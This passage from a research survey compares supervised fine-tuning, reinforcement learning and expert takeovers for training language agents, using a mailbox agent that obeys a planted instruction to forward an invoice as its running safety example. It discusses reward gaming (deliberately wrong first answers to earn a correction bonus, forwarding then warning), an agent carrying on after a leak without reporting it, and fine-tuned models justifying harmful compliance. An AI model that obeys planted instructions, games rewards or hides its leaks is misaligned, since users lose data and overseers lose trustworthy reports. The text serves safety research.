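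The reason improbable targets do damage is less clear. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to a gradient that grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues in effect reply that improbable tokens don't make the ordinary SFT gradient unbounded. They suggest instead that repeated updates move probability toward the new examples and away from older behavior.

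A rewriter could raise a safety edit's likelihood score by padding it with the agent's usual prose, without making the agent more likely to make the safe decision. For example, adding 160 tokens of that prose, at −0.4 each, to the 40-token edit would raise the average from −2.5 to −0.82. A safety rewriter would also need to reject unsafe rewrites before scoring the rest by likelihood, because the most probable version of the forwarding step is the forwarding call itself. Wang and colleagues state that their reward does not target safety behavior, and they recommend checking for changes in refusals after fine-tuning.

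### How a small average can hide the harmful step

Suppose the trained mailbox agent writes 5,000 tokens per episode and matches a safe teacher exactly on all but one. At that token, it chooses to forward the invoice with probability 0.6, compared with 0.001 for the teacher. The reverse KL there is 3.47, as in the earlier table, but the average over the episode's tokens is only 0.0007. That is less than a hundredth of the 0.10 that Li and colleagues measured for their best students, but the agent forwards the invoice in 60% of such episodes. If only one mailbox in 100 contains a planted instruction, the average over all mailboxes falls to 0.000007. A perfectly safe agent that words its messages slightly differently from the teacher would have a much higher average.

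A small enough distance guarantees similar behavior. Khan and colleagues prove that, for any score between 0 and 1, two policies' expected scores on a prompt differ by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence over the whole answer. The same argument applies to an episode that scores 1 if it is safe and 0 otherwise. To guarantee that the agent's safety rate is within one percentage point of the teacher's, the total KL would have to be at most 0.00005, or $10^{-8}$ per token over 5,000 tokens. An average of 0.10 per token is ten million times that limit. The agent may still be safe at that distance, but this bound can't guarantee it.

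The sample may not include the dangerous state. If a planted instruction appears in one episode in 1,000, a test of 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing none. In that case, no average over the test episodes can show how the agent responds to a planted instruction.

A developer can instead cut off the current agent's own rollouts right after a planted instruction and sample the agent's next action many times from each of these prefixes. This directly measures the rate of forwarding, whatever words the agent uses. Reporting the worst prefixes alongside the average would also reveal an agent that ignores nearly every planted instruction but reliably obeys one kind.

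## Correction traces compared with on-policy reinforcement learning

Sampling an agent's next step after prefixes it wrote itself can also show whether a training method works. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used such a test to compare imitation of corrected attempts with reinforcement learning. The corrected attempts resemble rewritten demonstrations, except that they fix a wrong answer rather than an unsafe act.

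### Two attempts at a math problem

In the test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, answered 500 held-out problems from MATH. After each answer, it received an instruction saying that the solution might contain an error and asking it to correct any error and rewrite the solution. The instruction was the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so the model had to determine which it was.

Kumar and colleagues tried two supervised methods. They ran three rounds of STaR, which samples two-attempt records from the model, keeps those in which a right answer follows a wrong one, and fine-tunes on them. Pair-SFT joins a wrong answer to a separate right answer to the same problem. Pair-SFT is closer to what an editor does, because the right answer replaces whatever the model wrote next. They also tested each method with added examples in which both attempts were right. The last row of the table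 shows SCoRe, their own RL method.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, right-to-right examples added | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, right-to-right examples added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
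| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The untrained model did worse on its second attempt because it changed many right answers to wrong ones. STaR made this problem worse, probably because its training examples included none in which a right answer stayed the same. Pair-SFT changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected only four more wrong answers than the untrained model out of 500 problems (0.8 points).

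The theory of fixed demonstrations suggested that a safety dataset should keep runs that needed no edit, and STaR's result is a practical reason to do so. But adding good runs is not enough, because the right-to-right examples made the Pair-SFT model stop correcting altogether.

### Other people's mistakes and the model's own

During Pair-SFT training, Kumar and colleagues measured how well the model corrected first attempts. The model got better at correcting a fixed set of attempts it had written before training, including those on validation problems, but much worse at correcting the attempts it wrote during training.

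This is a very mild form of covariate shift. The fixed attempts came from the same model a little earlier, but they were already a poor guide to how it would handle its current mistakes. Probably little of the decline came from training removing the easy mistakes and leaving the hard ones, because first-attempt accuracy after Pair-SFT was 52.4%, almost the same as before.

The coding results, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, show the same gap. On MBPP-R, a test of repairing faulty programs written by another model, Pair-SFT scored 59.8% and SCoRe 60.6%, up from 47.3% for the untrained model. A developer who ran only this test would have thought the two methods about equally good. On HumanEval, where the model revises its own programs, the second attempt was 12.2 points better than the first after SCoRe and 1.8 points worse after Pair-SFT.

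### Behavior collapse and SCoRe's reward

The Pair-SFT model that never changed an answer has a different problem, which Kumar and colleagues call *behavior collapse*. A model can do well on the training problems by learning to correct itself, or by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it. The training data don't favor correction, so the model may learn to repeat its answer instead.

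A model trained on its own attempts can still fail to learn to correct itself. When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary RL over two successive attempts and rewarded the second answer, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon learned to keep its first answer most of the time.

SCoRe therefore uses RL in two stages. In Stage I, the model earns its reward for the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It keeps making its usual mistakes, so it has something to correct. Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and leaving out the KL penalty, the total is

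$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

| First attempt, second attempt | No bonus | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |

A wrong answer followed by a right one earns more reward than two right answers whenever $\alpha$ is above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend. In principle, the model could increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. It doesn't seem to have done so, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with the bonus and without it. The same bonus would be riskier in safety training. If it rewarded the mailbox agent for warning the user *after* forwarding an invoice, the agent could earn more by forwarding invoices and then warning the user.

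SCoRe turned an 11.2-point drop in accuracy between attempts into a 4.4-point gain, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. SCoRe also had fewer wrong answers to correct, and the share it corrected rose from 9.5% to 14.5%.

Both stages contributed to the result. Without Stage I, the gain from the first attempt to the second was 2.2 points, and without the bonus it was 2.6. RL on single attempts produced the most accurate first attempts, at 61.8%, but its second attempts were 2.4 points less accurate. In some runs, the researchers used the original model's first attempts as starting points for RL, which they found especially useful when data were limited. Text from an older model can therefore help if the current model writes the continuation.

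SCoRe trained only one round of correction, and the model got no outside feedback, unlike an agent that sees tool results.

### Later work on self-correction

Adding more corrections to the SFT data doesn't seem to help. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Kang and colleagues that varied the share of corrective examples. Whatever the share, the models changed a wrong answer to a right one only 3% to 5% of the time. They fluently wrote phrases such as "let me recheck" but then usually repeated the same answer.

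Zhao and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between writing a solution and deciding whether to keep or revise it. A solution may take hundreds of tokens and the decision only one, so a loss summed over tokens mostly trains the solution. RL gives the solution and the decision the same score, and in their arithmetic experiments it mainly improved the decision. The token count can't be the whole explanation, though, because the RL update also sums a term for every token.

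Removing mistakes from the data doesn't teach a model to correct them either. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn to backtrack when trained with RL but not when trained on the shortest correct paths. An editor who replaces the forwarding call with a safe step produces this kind of mistake-free path.

RL also has limits. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied it to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that reasoned poorly in Korean. Accuracy on Korean versions of GSM8K and MATH rose by only 0.2 to 3.4 points. When given wrong solutions to revise, the trained models actually corrected themselves in 2% to 29% of cases.

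A likely reason is that the models almost never produced a good Korean correction for RL to reward. Llama 3.1 8B averaged a loss of 5.8 per token on Korean corrections, compared with 2.7 on English ones. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on solutions by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that moved from English to Korean, and found that RL worked much better afterwards. However, their reward covered only the final answer and its format, so the lack of a bonus like SCoRe's may also have kept correction rates low.

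### Whether SFT only memorizes

Self-correction is only one skill, and SFT might do better on others. The best-known broader comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model combines four card values to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions as "north" or "east" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule in both tests.

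The researchers also changed the model's visual input by switching the color of the card suits or replacing New York with other cities. SFT and RL started from the same checkpoint and, in the rule tests, used the same amount of computation.

| Change in the test | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text version | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, image version | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
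| Direction words, text version | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, image version | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colors | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The model could probably still navigate after its score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. A model that always answers "north" would fail nearly every step of a test that requires "left" or "right", even if it could navigate. But ignoring a rule in the prompt is a serious fault in an agent, because its user may set new limits for each task.

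RL's advantage in the card game also depended on practice at revising answers after a checker responded to them. Accuracy under the new rule rose by 5.99 points when training allowed up to 10 checks, but by only 0.48 with one check. RL failed completely without SFT, because the original model's answers rambled too much for the checker to score. It also couldn't fix a checkpoint that SFT had already overfitted to the old rule.

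*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the general claim that SFT doesn't generalize. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 math problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at math but little elsewhere, as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, it had also improved on programming, from 37.5% to 55.1%, and on graduate-level science questions, from 44.1% to 63.3%. Scores on several other tasks fell before they rose, so a developer who stopped early would have concluded that the training didn't generalize.

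Data quality and model size mattered too. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems lowered the programming score to 20.4%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test, even with the good data. With the same questions and number of updates, SFT beat RL on all five reasoning benchmarks, although the two used different amounts of computation.

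After the same SFT on long math reasoning, the models complied with harmful requests much more often, though nothing in the data concerned such requests. The rise was much smaller when Ren and colleagues trained on the solutions without the long reasoning. Models trained with the reasoning justified complying, for example as being "for educational purposes", in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% for models trained without it and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, including their own refusals. An editor who writes long, persistent reasoning into safe trajectories could cause the same problem.

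The amount of data also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that RL usually trains on many answers to each question, while SFT trains on one. Their RL run on math raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one right answer per question did worse, but SFT on about 39,000 right answers, as many as RL had produced, came close. When they added about 98,000 wrong answers to match the total number of answers in the RL run, SFT did about as well as RL.

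The best SFT dataset did better than RL, but 90% of it came from the RL-trained model, so a developer would have to run RL first. Adding wrong answers may work because many of their intermediate steps are right. Unsafe runs could also contain useful steps, but SFT on them would teach the unsafe act too unless the developer masked it.

Answer format may account for part of the gap on these benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the RL model scored 45.7% and some of the SFT models scored about 1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so those SFT models were probably answering in a form that the grader couldn't parse.

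*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes part of the gap to the data, and filters SFT examples to narrow it in models that read images. Poor generalization therefore looks like a common result of how people use SFT, not a fixed property of the loss.

### What the model forgets

There is stronger evidence that SFT damages *existing* abilities more than RL does. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average loss on the others, which included two sets of safety prompts. For SFT, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For RL, they used REINFORCE, a classic algorithm, with a score of 1 or 0 for each answer, and GRPO, a newer one that scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question. The table gives the gain on the target task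 and then the loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

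In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, so a poor choice of learning rate probably doesn't explain the result.

They argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from its starting point, whichever training method is used. They measure this distance by the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, on prompts from the new task. To test this with little compute, they trained a small network to recognize items of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could be right in many ways. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how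 much it forgot about clothing.

In this small network, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL, compared with 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which set of correct digit labels lay closest to the original network's own answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' results with a trained rewriter.

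Chen and colleagues found that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. The results of Li, Liang and colleagues are also evidence against a simple rule, because their penalty on distance did not reliably preserve software agents' other abilities.

Theory helps explain why RL tends to stay close to the starting model. The nearest fully successful distribution is the model's own answers with the failures removed, as in Lee and colleagues' formula for safe replies. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a score of 1 or 0 converges to the nearest fully successful policy that the model can represent.

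Staying close to the original policy is a drawback for safety because it can leave other unsafe behavior unchanged. If the reward depends only on whether the mailbox agent forwards invoices, the nearest successful policy stops forwarding them and changes little else. An agent that also tends to paste passwords into public forms could keep doing so.

### The model's own samples, negative feedback and the reward

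RL differs from SFT in several ways at once. The model trains on its own outputs, it can learn from bad ones, and a score replaces the example to copy. The update equations help separate these. For a fixed target $y^*$, *GFT* (2026) writes the SFT update as if the model had sampled its own answers:

$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

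RL with a score $r$ of 1 or 0 uses

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

SFT therefore resembles RL that rewards one exact text and divides the reward by that text's probability. If the mailbox agent would write a particular warning once in 1,000 attempts, RL reinforces that warning about once in 1,000 rollouts, while SFT reinforces it every time the example comes up. This is why SFT can move the agent far from its usual behavior.

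*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that if the SFT examples are instead the model's own successful answers, the SFT update points in the same direction as a REINFORCE update with a score of 1 or 0. This holds only while the answers come from the current model. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers from the *original* model still caused severe forgetting. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model forgot little or nothing and did about as well as or better than ordinary SFT on the target task.

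Shenfeld and colleagues tested the model's own samples and negative feedback separately on science questions, using four training methods.

| | Learns only from right answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers from the current model** | REINFORCE with a score of 1 or 0 | GRPO |
| **Answers from elsewhere** | SFT | SimPO, which compares right answers with wrong ones |

The two methods in the top row behaved similarly and caused little forgetting, while SimPO caused about as much as SFT. The difference in forgetting therefore comes from using the model's own samples, not from negative feedback. Chen and colleagues also found that removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

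How RL scores its samples matters more for learning the new task than for avoiding forgetting. On arithmetic, the Llama model gained 60.4 points with GRPO and 7.5 with REINFORCE, and neither method caused forgetting. GRPO makes answers that score below the model's average less likely, while plain REINFORCE with a score of 1 or 0 does not. But GRPO also rescales the scores, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from negative feedback.

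SCoRe shows that the reward also matters for self-correction, since ordinary RL on the model's own attempts led to behavior collapse. When Kumar and colleagues replaced RL with STaR in Stage II, second-attempt accuracy fell from 64.4% to 58.4%. That change removed the bonus and the negative feedback and made the samples less current, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these.

The balance may also depend on the model's size. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the correct program from two to five candidates, removing one ingredient of RL at a time. Training on the model's own current outputs mattered most at 1.5 billion parameters and much less at 14 billion. At the larger size, learning from wrong answers helped keep training stable. A method using pairs of good and bad answers collected in advance also nearly matched full RL there, with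 less than a fifth of the compute. But each example required only one judgment, so the models never had to continue from their own earlier mistakes, as agents do.

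## Expert corrections inside the student's own episodes

A developer can give a student practice at recovering from its own mistakes by letting it begin an episode and having an expert, usually a stronger model, either take over partway or supply the right action at each turn. The main tests of this DAgger-like idea on language agents involve fixing software bugs.

### Taking over at a random turn

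Lauffer and colleagues, who measured how student and expert histories drift apart, call their version *on-policy expert corrections*. They collect each correction as follows:

1. Draw the number of turns the student will take, from 0 to 30, with equal probability.
2. Let the student work on the bug for that many turns.
3. Rewrite the history in the expert's format, including the system prompt and the tool calls, and let the expert finish. Nobody tells the expert that another model took the earlier turns.
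4. Run the project's unit tests and keep the episode only if the final patch passes all of them.
5. Train the student on the expert's turns. The student's own turns stay in the context, but the loss skips them.

In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug in a program that checks configuration files. The expert then found the bug, wrote a patch and tested it.

In plain DAgger, the expert supplies one action at a time, and unit tests can't check a single action. Letting the expert finish the episode makes the tests usable, but later prefixes then contain the expert's turns as well as the student's. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore lacks DAgger's guarantee. They also note that the student's part of each episode goes out of date as training changes the student.

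Passing the tests was too weak a filter, because in some episodes the agent fixed the bug despite getting stuck in a loop. Lauffer and colleagues therefore dropped any episode with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter student that had already been trained to imitate 2,000 runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks with human-checked descriptions and tests.

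| Further training | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| The 40.0% recipe without the repetition filter | 36.4% |
| The 40.0% recipe with loss on the student's turns too | 31.8% |

The even mixture beat 3,000 expert runs with about a third less data, but by only 15 bugs. A score near 39% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. A 7-billion-parameter student with a different expert also gained more from corrections than from full expert runs, which supports the result. The effect of training on the student's own turns is harder to attribute to chance, since the larger student fixed 41 fewer bugs and lost nearly all of its improvement.

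For the smaller student, computing the loss on its own turns made no difference, but training improved its score only with the repetition filter. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier-to-run set of bugs, the student scored 13.3% before training, 17% after training with the filter and 11% after training without it. The filter removed only 8.5% of the smaller student's episodes and 3.6% of the larger one's. A loop fills an episode with nearly identical actions, so a few such episodes can have a large effect on the weights.

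Lauffer and colleagues also report that later takeovers help more. They trained the student on each of three sets, which all contained 372 corrections and 372 full expert runs. The student fixed 31.0% of bugs when the expert had taken over by turn 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The largest gap is eight bugs, so the evidence is weak. The sets also differ in their tasks. An episode is dropped if the student submits a patch before the expert takes over, so late takeovers come from tasks on which the student was slow.

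### Sharing the turns

Li and colleagues tested two other ways of dividing an episode between a student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher. In their DAgger-style method, one of the two is picked at random to take each turn. The teacher takes every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three. In their AggreVaTe-style method, the student takes up to 40 turns and the teacher finishes. This method divides control as AggreVaTe does but doesn't estimate how serious each mistake is. In both methods, the teacher also supplies the action it would have taken on each of the student's turns, so the student trains on the teacher's action for every turn.

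The table gives the share of bugs fixed on the 466 tasks of SWE-bench Verified that the researchers could run.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| RL (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The low RL scores are weak evidence against RL. The RL runs used only 293 tasks, while the other methods could draw on 2,338, and a student that fixes 8% of bugs rarely earns a reward to learn from. The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because SFT kept 684 teacher runs that passed the tests, whereas the DAgger-style method started from 512 episodes in each of five rounds and kept every one that ended in a valid patch. But the DAgger-style student still did better when Li and colleagues matched the number of training samples.

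Much of the improvement from SFT may have come from learning to submit an answer. The untrained 4B student submitted a patch for 52.1% of tasks, and about 21.5% of those patches worked. After SFT, it submitted one for 97.6% of tasks, and 23.5% of those worked. The DAgger-style student submitted about as often, but 27.9% of its patches worked. These shares aren't strictly comparable, since the untrained student may have submitted mainly on easier tasks, but they suggest that DAgger-style training improved the quality of the patches.

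It did so with prefixes that are still far from those the student would see in deployment. When the teacher takes 60% of turns, the student has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of taking the first 10 alone. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply, because the teacher's share never fell below 60%. The AggreVaTe-style method gives the student much longer stretches alone but scored 2.5 to 2.8 points lower, so closeness to the student's own rollouts can't be all that matters. Frequent teacher turns may help by keeping episodes productive enough to learn from.

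### How long the expert should stay

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) varies the length of the takeover. On 70 command-line tasks, three teacher turns after a random handover scored 7.8 points higher than one turn, and about the same as letting the teacher finish. They also beat the best result from full demonstrations by 5.4 points, with an estimated 83% less spending on the teacher. On ALFWorld, a text-based household game, three turns scored 3.8 points below full takeovers, and five turns narrowed the gap to 1.8.

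Keeping only successful takeovers, as Lauffer and colleagues did, brought no clear gain in accuracy. Calling the teacher only after the student had failed cut the teacher's cost by 30% on a question-answering task and 42% on ALFWorld, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the same work, RL matched the accuracy of one-turn takeovers on question answering but needed about four to six times the compute.

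Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, collect new student prefixes throughout training. Their method, OLIVE, lets a 1.7-billion-parameter student take 5 or 10 turns, then has a 32-billion-parameter teacher take up to 5 more. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the student's success rate rose from 0.1% to 7.5%, while on-policy distillation left it at zero. In the mailbox, distillation would make the forwarding call less likely, but the rest of that episode would still take place after the invoice had been forwarded. If the teacher took over before the call, the student would see how a good episode continues from that point.

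Fresh prefixes seem to matter over longer training. With GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher, imitating fixed ScienceWorld runs worked better than OLIVE for the first two passes through the data, but then stalled. OLIVE kept improving and finished 13% ahead after five passes. On reasoning puzzles, Wang and colleagues also found that fresh prefixes worked better and caused less forgetting than an offline version of Lauffer and colleagues' method.

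### When a student imitates its own successes

Lauffer and colleagues also trained each student on episodes it had completed alone, keeping only those that passed both the unit tests and the repetition filter. The smaller student gained little if anything, and the larger one got much worse. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own fresh, correct answers works well and causes little forgetting, but they trained on single answers. An episode that fixes a bug after 60 turns can include dozens of poor turns, and SFT trains the student to copy all of them.

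The same could happen with safety. Suppose the mailbox agent tries to forward the invoice, the server rejects the address, and the agent then writes a good summary. No invoice has left the mailbox, so a check on the outcome would pass the episode. SFT on the whole episode would then teach the agent to try forwarding invoices.

A student's own work is more useful when something checks each step. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that test chip designs. A simulator scored every draft, so they could keep only revisions that clearly improved on the previous draft. While the student was weak, the teacher's revisions of the student's drafts made better training data than drafts and revisions written by the teacher. Once the student had caught up, its own revisions became competitive. A final stage of training on them raised its pass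 rate from 67.0% to 69.2%, compared with 63.9% for the teacher.

The second lesson from Lauffer and colleagues is to mix sources of data. In their early experiments, corrections and full expert runs worked better together than either did alone. A likely reason is that a correction starting at turn 20 gives the student nothing to imitate for the first 19 turns, while a full run shows how to begin. It is less clear how best to combine the sources. DAgger pools everything, but Zhang and colleagues got better results by training on each stage's data in turn than by pooling it.

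### From fixing bugs to avoiding harm

All of these results concern competence. No published study seems to have trained a tool-using agent on expert takeovers and then measured whether it acts safely. In related work, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses a safe teacher to score the student's own text instead of taking over, and Yin and colleagues have the agent repair its own failures without an outside expert.

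The closest safety test is *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model that controls a simulated household robot. When the robot breaks a safety rule, GPT-4o identifies the responsible step and writes short feedback. The simulator returns to that step, and the robot's own model tries again with the feedback in view. A judge rejects any repair that relies on facts found only in the feedback, to guard against hindsight. The researchers then delete the feedback and train the model to prefer the new action to the old one.

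The first number in the table is the share of tasks the robot completed safely, and the second is the share it completed, safely or not.

| Training | Original tasks | Tasks with new target objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% / 65.6% | 4.8% / 80.3% |
| SFT on safe, successful runs | 21.9% / 59.4% | 43.4% / 75.5% |
| SafeBranch | 28.1% / 59.4% | 46.9% / 69.4% |

Both methods made the robot much safer when it acted on its own, but it completed fewer tasks, and most tasks still ended unsafely or unfinished. SafeBranch's advantage over SFT is small. The scores on the original tasks are consistent with a test of only 32 tasks, in which case SafeBranch safely completed just two more than SFT. The experiment supports repairing an agent's own unsafe steps, but it doesn't test expert takeovers because no expert acts during the episodes.

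### A sandbox and a rule for stepping in

A safety version would first need a resettable sandbox, as re-running edited episodes does. The forwarding call has to return "message forwarded" without sending the invoice. A developer can reset the mailbox by replaying the earlier actions or by restoring a saved snapshot, as *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes.

The developer would also need a rule for when the expert takes over. Random handover works poorly if the danger is confined to a single turn. Suppose the agent reads the planted instruction just before turn 4, and the student takes a random number of turns, from 0 to 30, before the expert takes over. The expert responds to the planted instruction in only 4 of the 31 cases, or 13%, and the student wrote all three earlier turns in only one of those 4. In the other 27 cases, the student responds to the instruction itself, and the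 loss excludes that response.

Random handover could even do harm. If the student forwards the invoice and the expert then writes a good summary without mentioning the leak, a filter that checks only whether the user's task was done would keep the episode. Training on it would teach the student to carry on after a leak without mentioning it. The filter therefore has to check the expert's turns for safety as well.

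In robotics, one variant of DAgger lets a human decide when to take over, and others use a learned gate. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) has the teacher accept or correct each piece of text the student proposes. SafeBranch checks some rules before an action runs, such as not touching an electrical outlet with wet hands, and others after the task ends, such as not leaving the sink running. A mail agent would need a check before it forwards a document, whereas a shared link that should have expired may show up only at the end of the task.

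If the expert always steps in before the harm, the student gets no practice at responding after it, just as with edited runs. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* discards prefixes in which the harm has already happened, because no next action can prevent it. A developer who also wants the agent to learn to stop and warn the user could let some sandboxed episodes run past the forwarding call before bringing in the expert.

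The expert also has to behave well after a history it didn't write. *PIVOT* (2026) reports that a teacher continuing a student's failed reasoning was split between correcting the error and building on it. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), a teacher that seldom completed a simulated shopping task from the first turn completed 14% and 32% of the episodes it took over from students. An expert can therefore do better or worse after taking over from a student than its own episodes suggest. Before collecting any training data, a developer should give the expert a batch of the student's unsafe prefixes and count how often it stops the harm, reports it or adds to it.

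## Weaker agents learning from stronger models' corrected trajectories

The expert in a takeover experiment is usually a much stronger model than the student, and so is the editor of many rewritten runs. But the strongest available editor may not produce the best training data for a small student, which sometimes learns more from a weaker teacher or simpler demonstrations. Researchers call this the *learnability gap*. A strong teacher's reasoning can be too long, too complex or too unfamiliar in style for the student, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*.

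### The gap on math problems

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on worked solutions to problems from the MATH training set. They compared training on long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that questions its own steps and tries alternatives, with training on short solutions by an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared training on solutions by a 72-billion-parameter teacher with training on solutions by a 3-billion-parameter one. In each comparison, they kept only problems that both teachers had solved, so wrong solutions can't explain the results.

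If $P$ is a student's average accuracy on five math benchmarks after training, the two gaps are

$$\Delta_{\text{Long}} = P_{\text{Long}} - P_{\text{Short}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{Large}} = P_{\text{Large}} - P_{\text{Small}}.$$

A negative gap means that the student learned more from the short solutions or the small teacher.

| Student | $\Delta_{\text{Long}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{Large}}$ |
|---|---|---|
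| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Every student model with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short solutions, and every larger one did better when trained on long solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 10.7 points lower on MATH and 7.9 points lower on GSM8K when trained on long solutions instead of short ones. Both test sets are large, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

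The evidence on teacher size is weaker. Only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, and most of the 3.5-point gap for the smallest comes from five problems in one competition. When Li, Yue and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of Gemma and Llama teachers, no student of 3 billion parameters or fewer lost more than 1.9 points by learning from the larger teacher, and some gained. Long, winding reasoning therefore seems to cause small students more trouble than the size of the teacher does.

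### Capacity, style or missing knowledge

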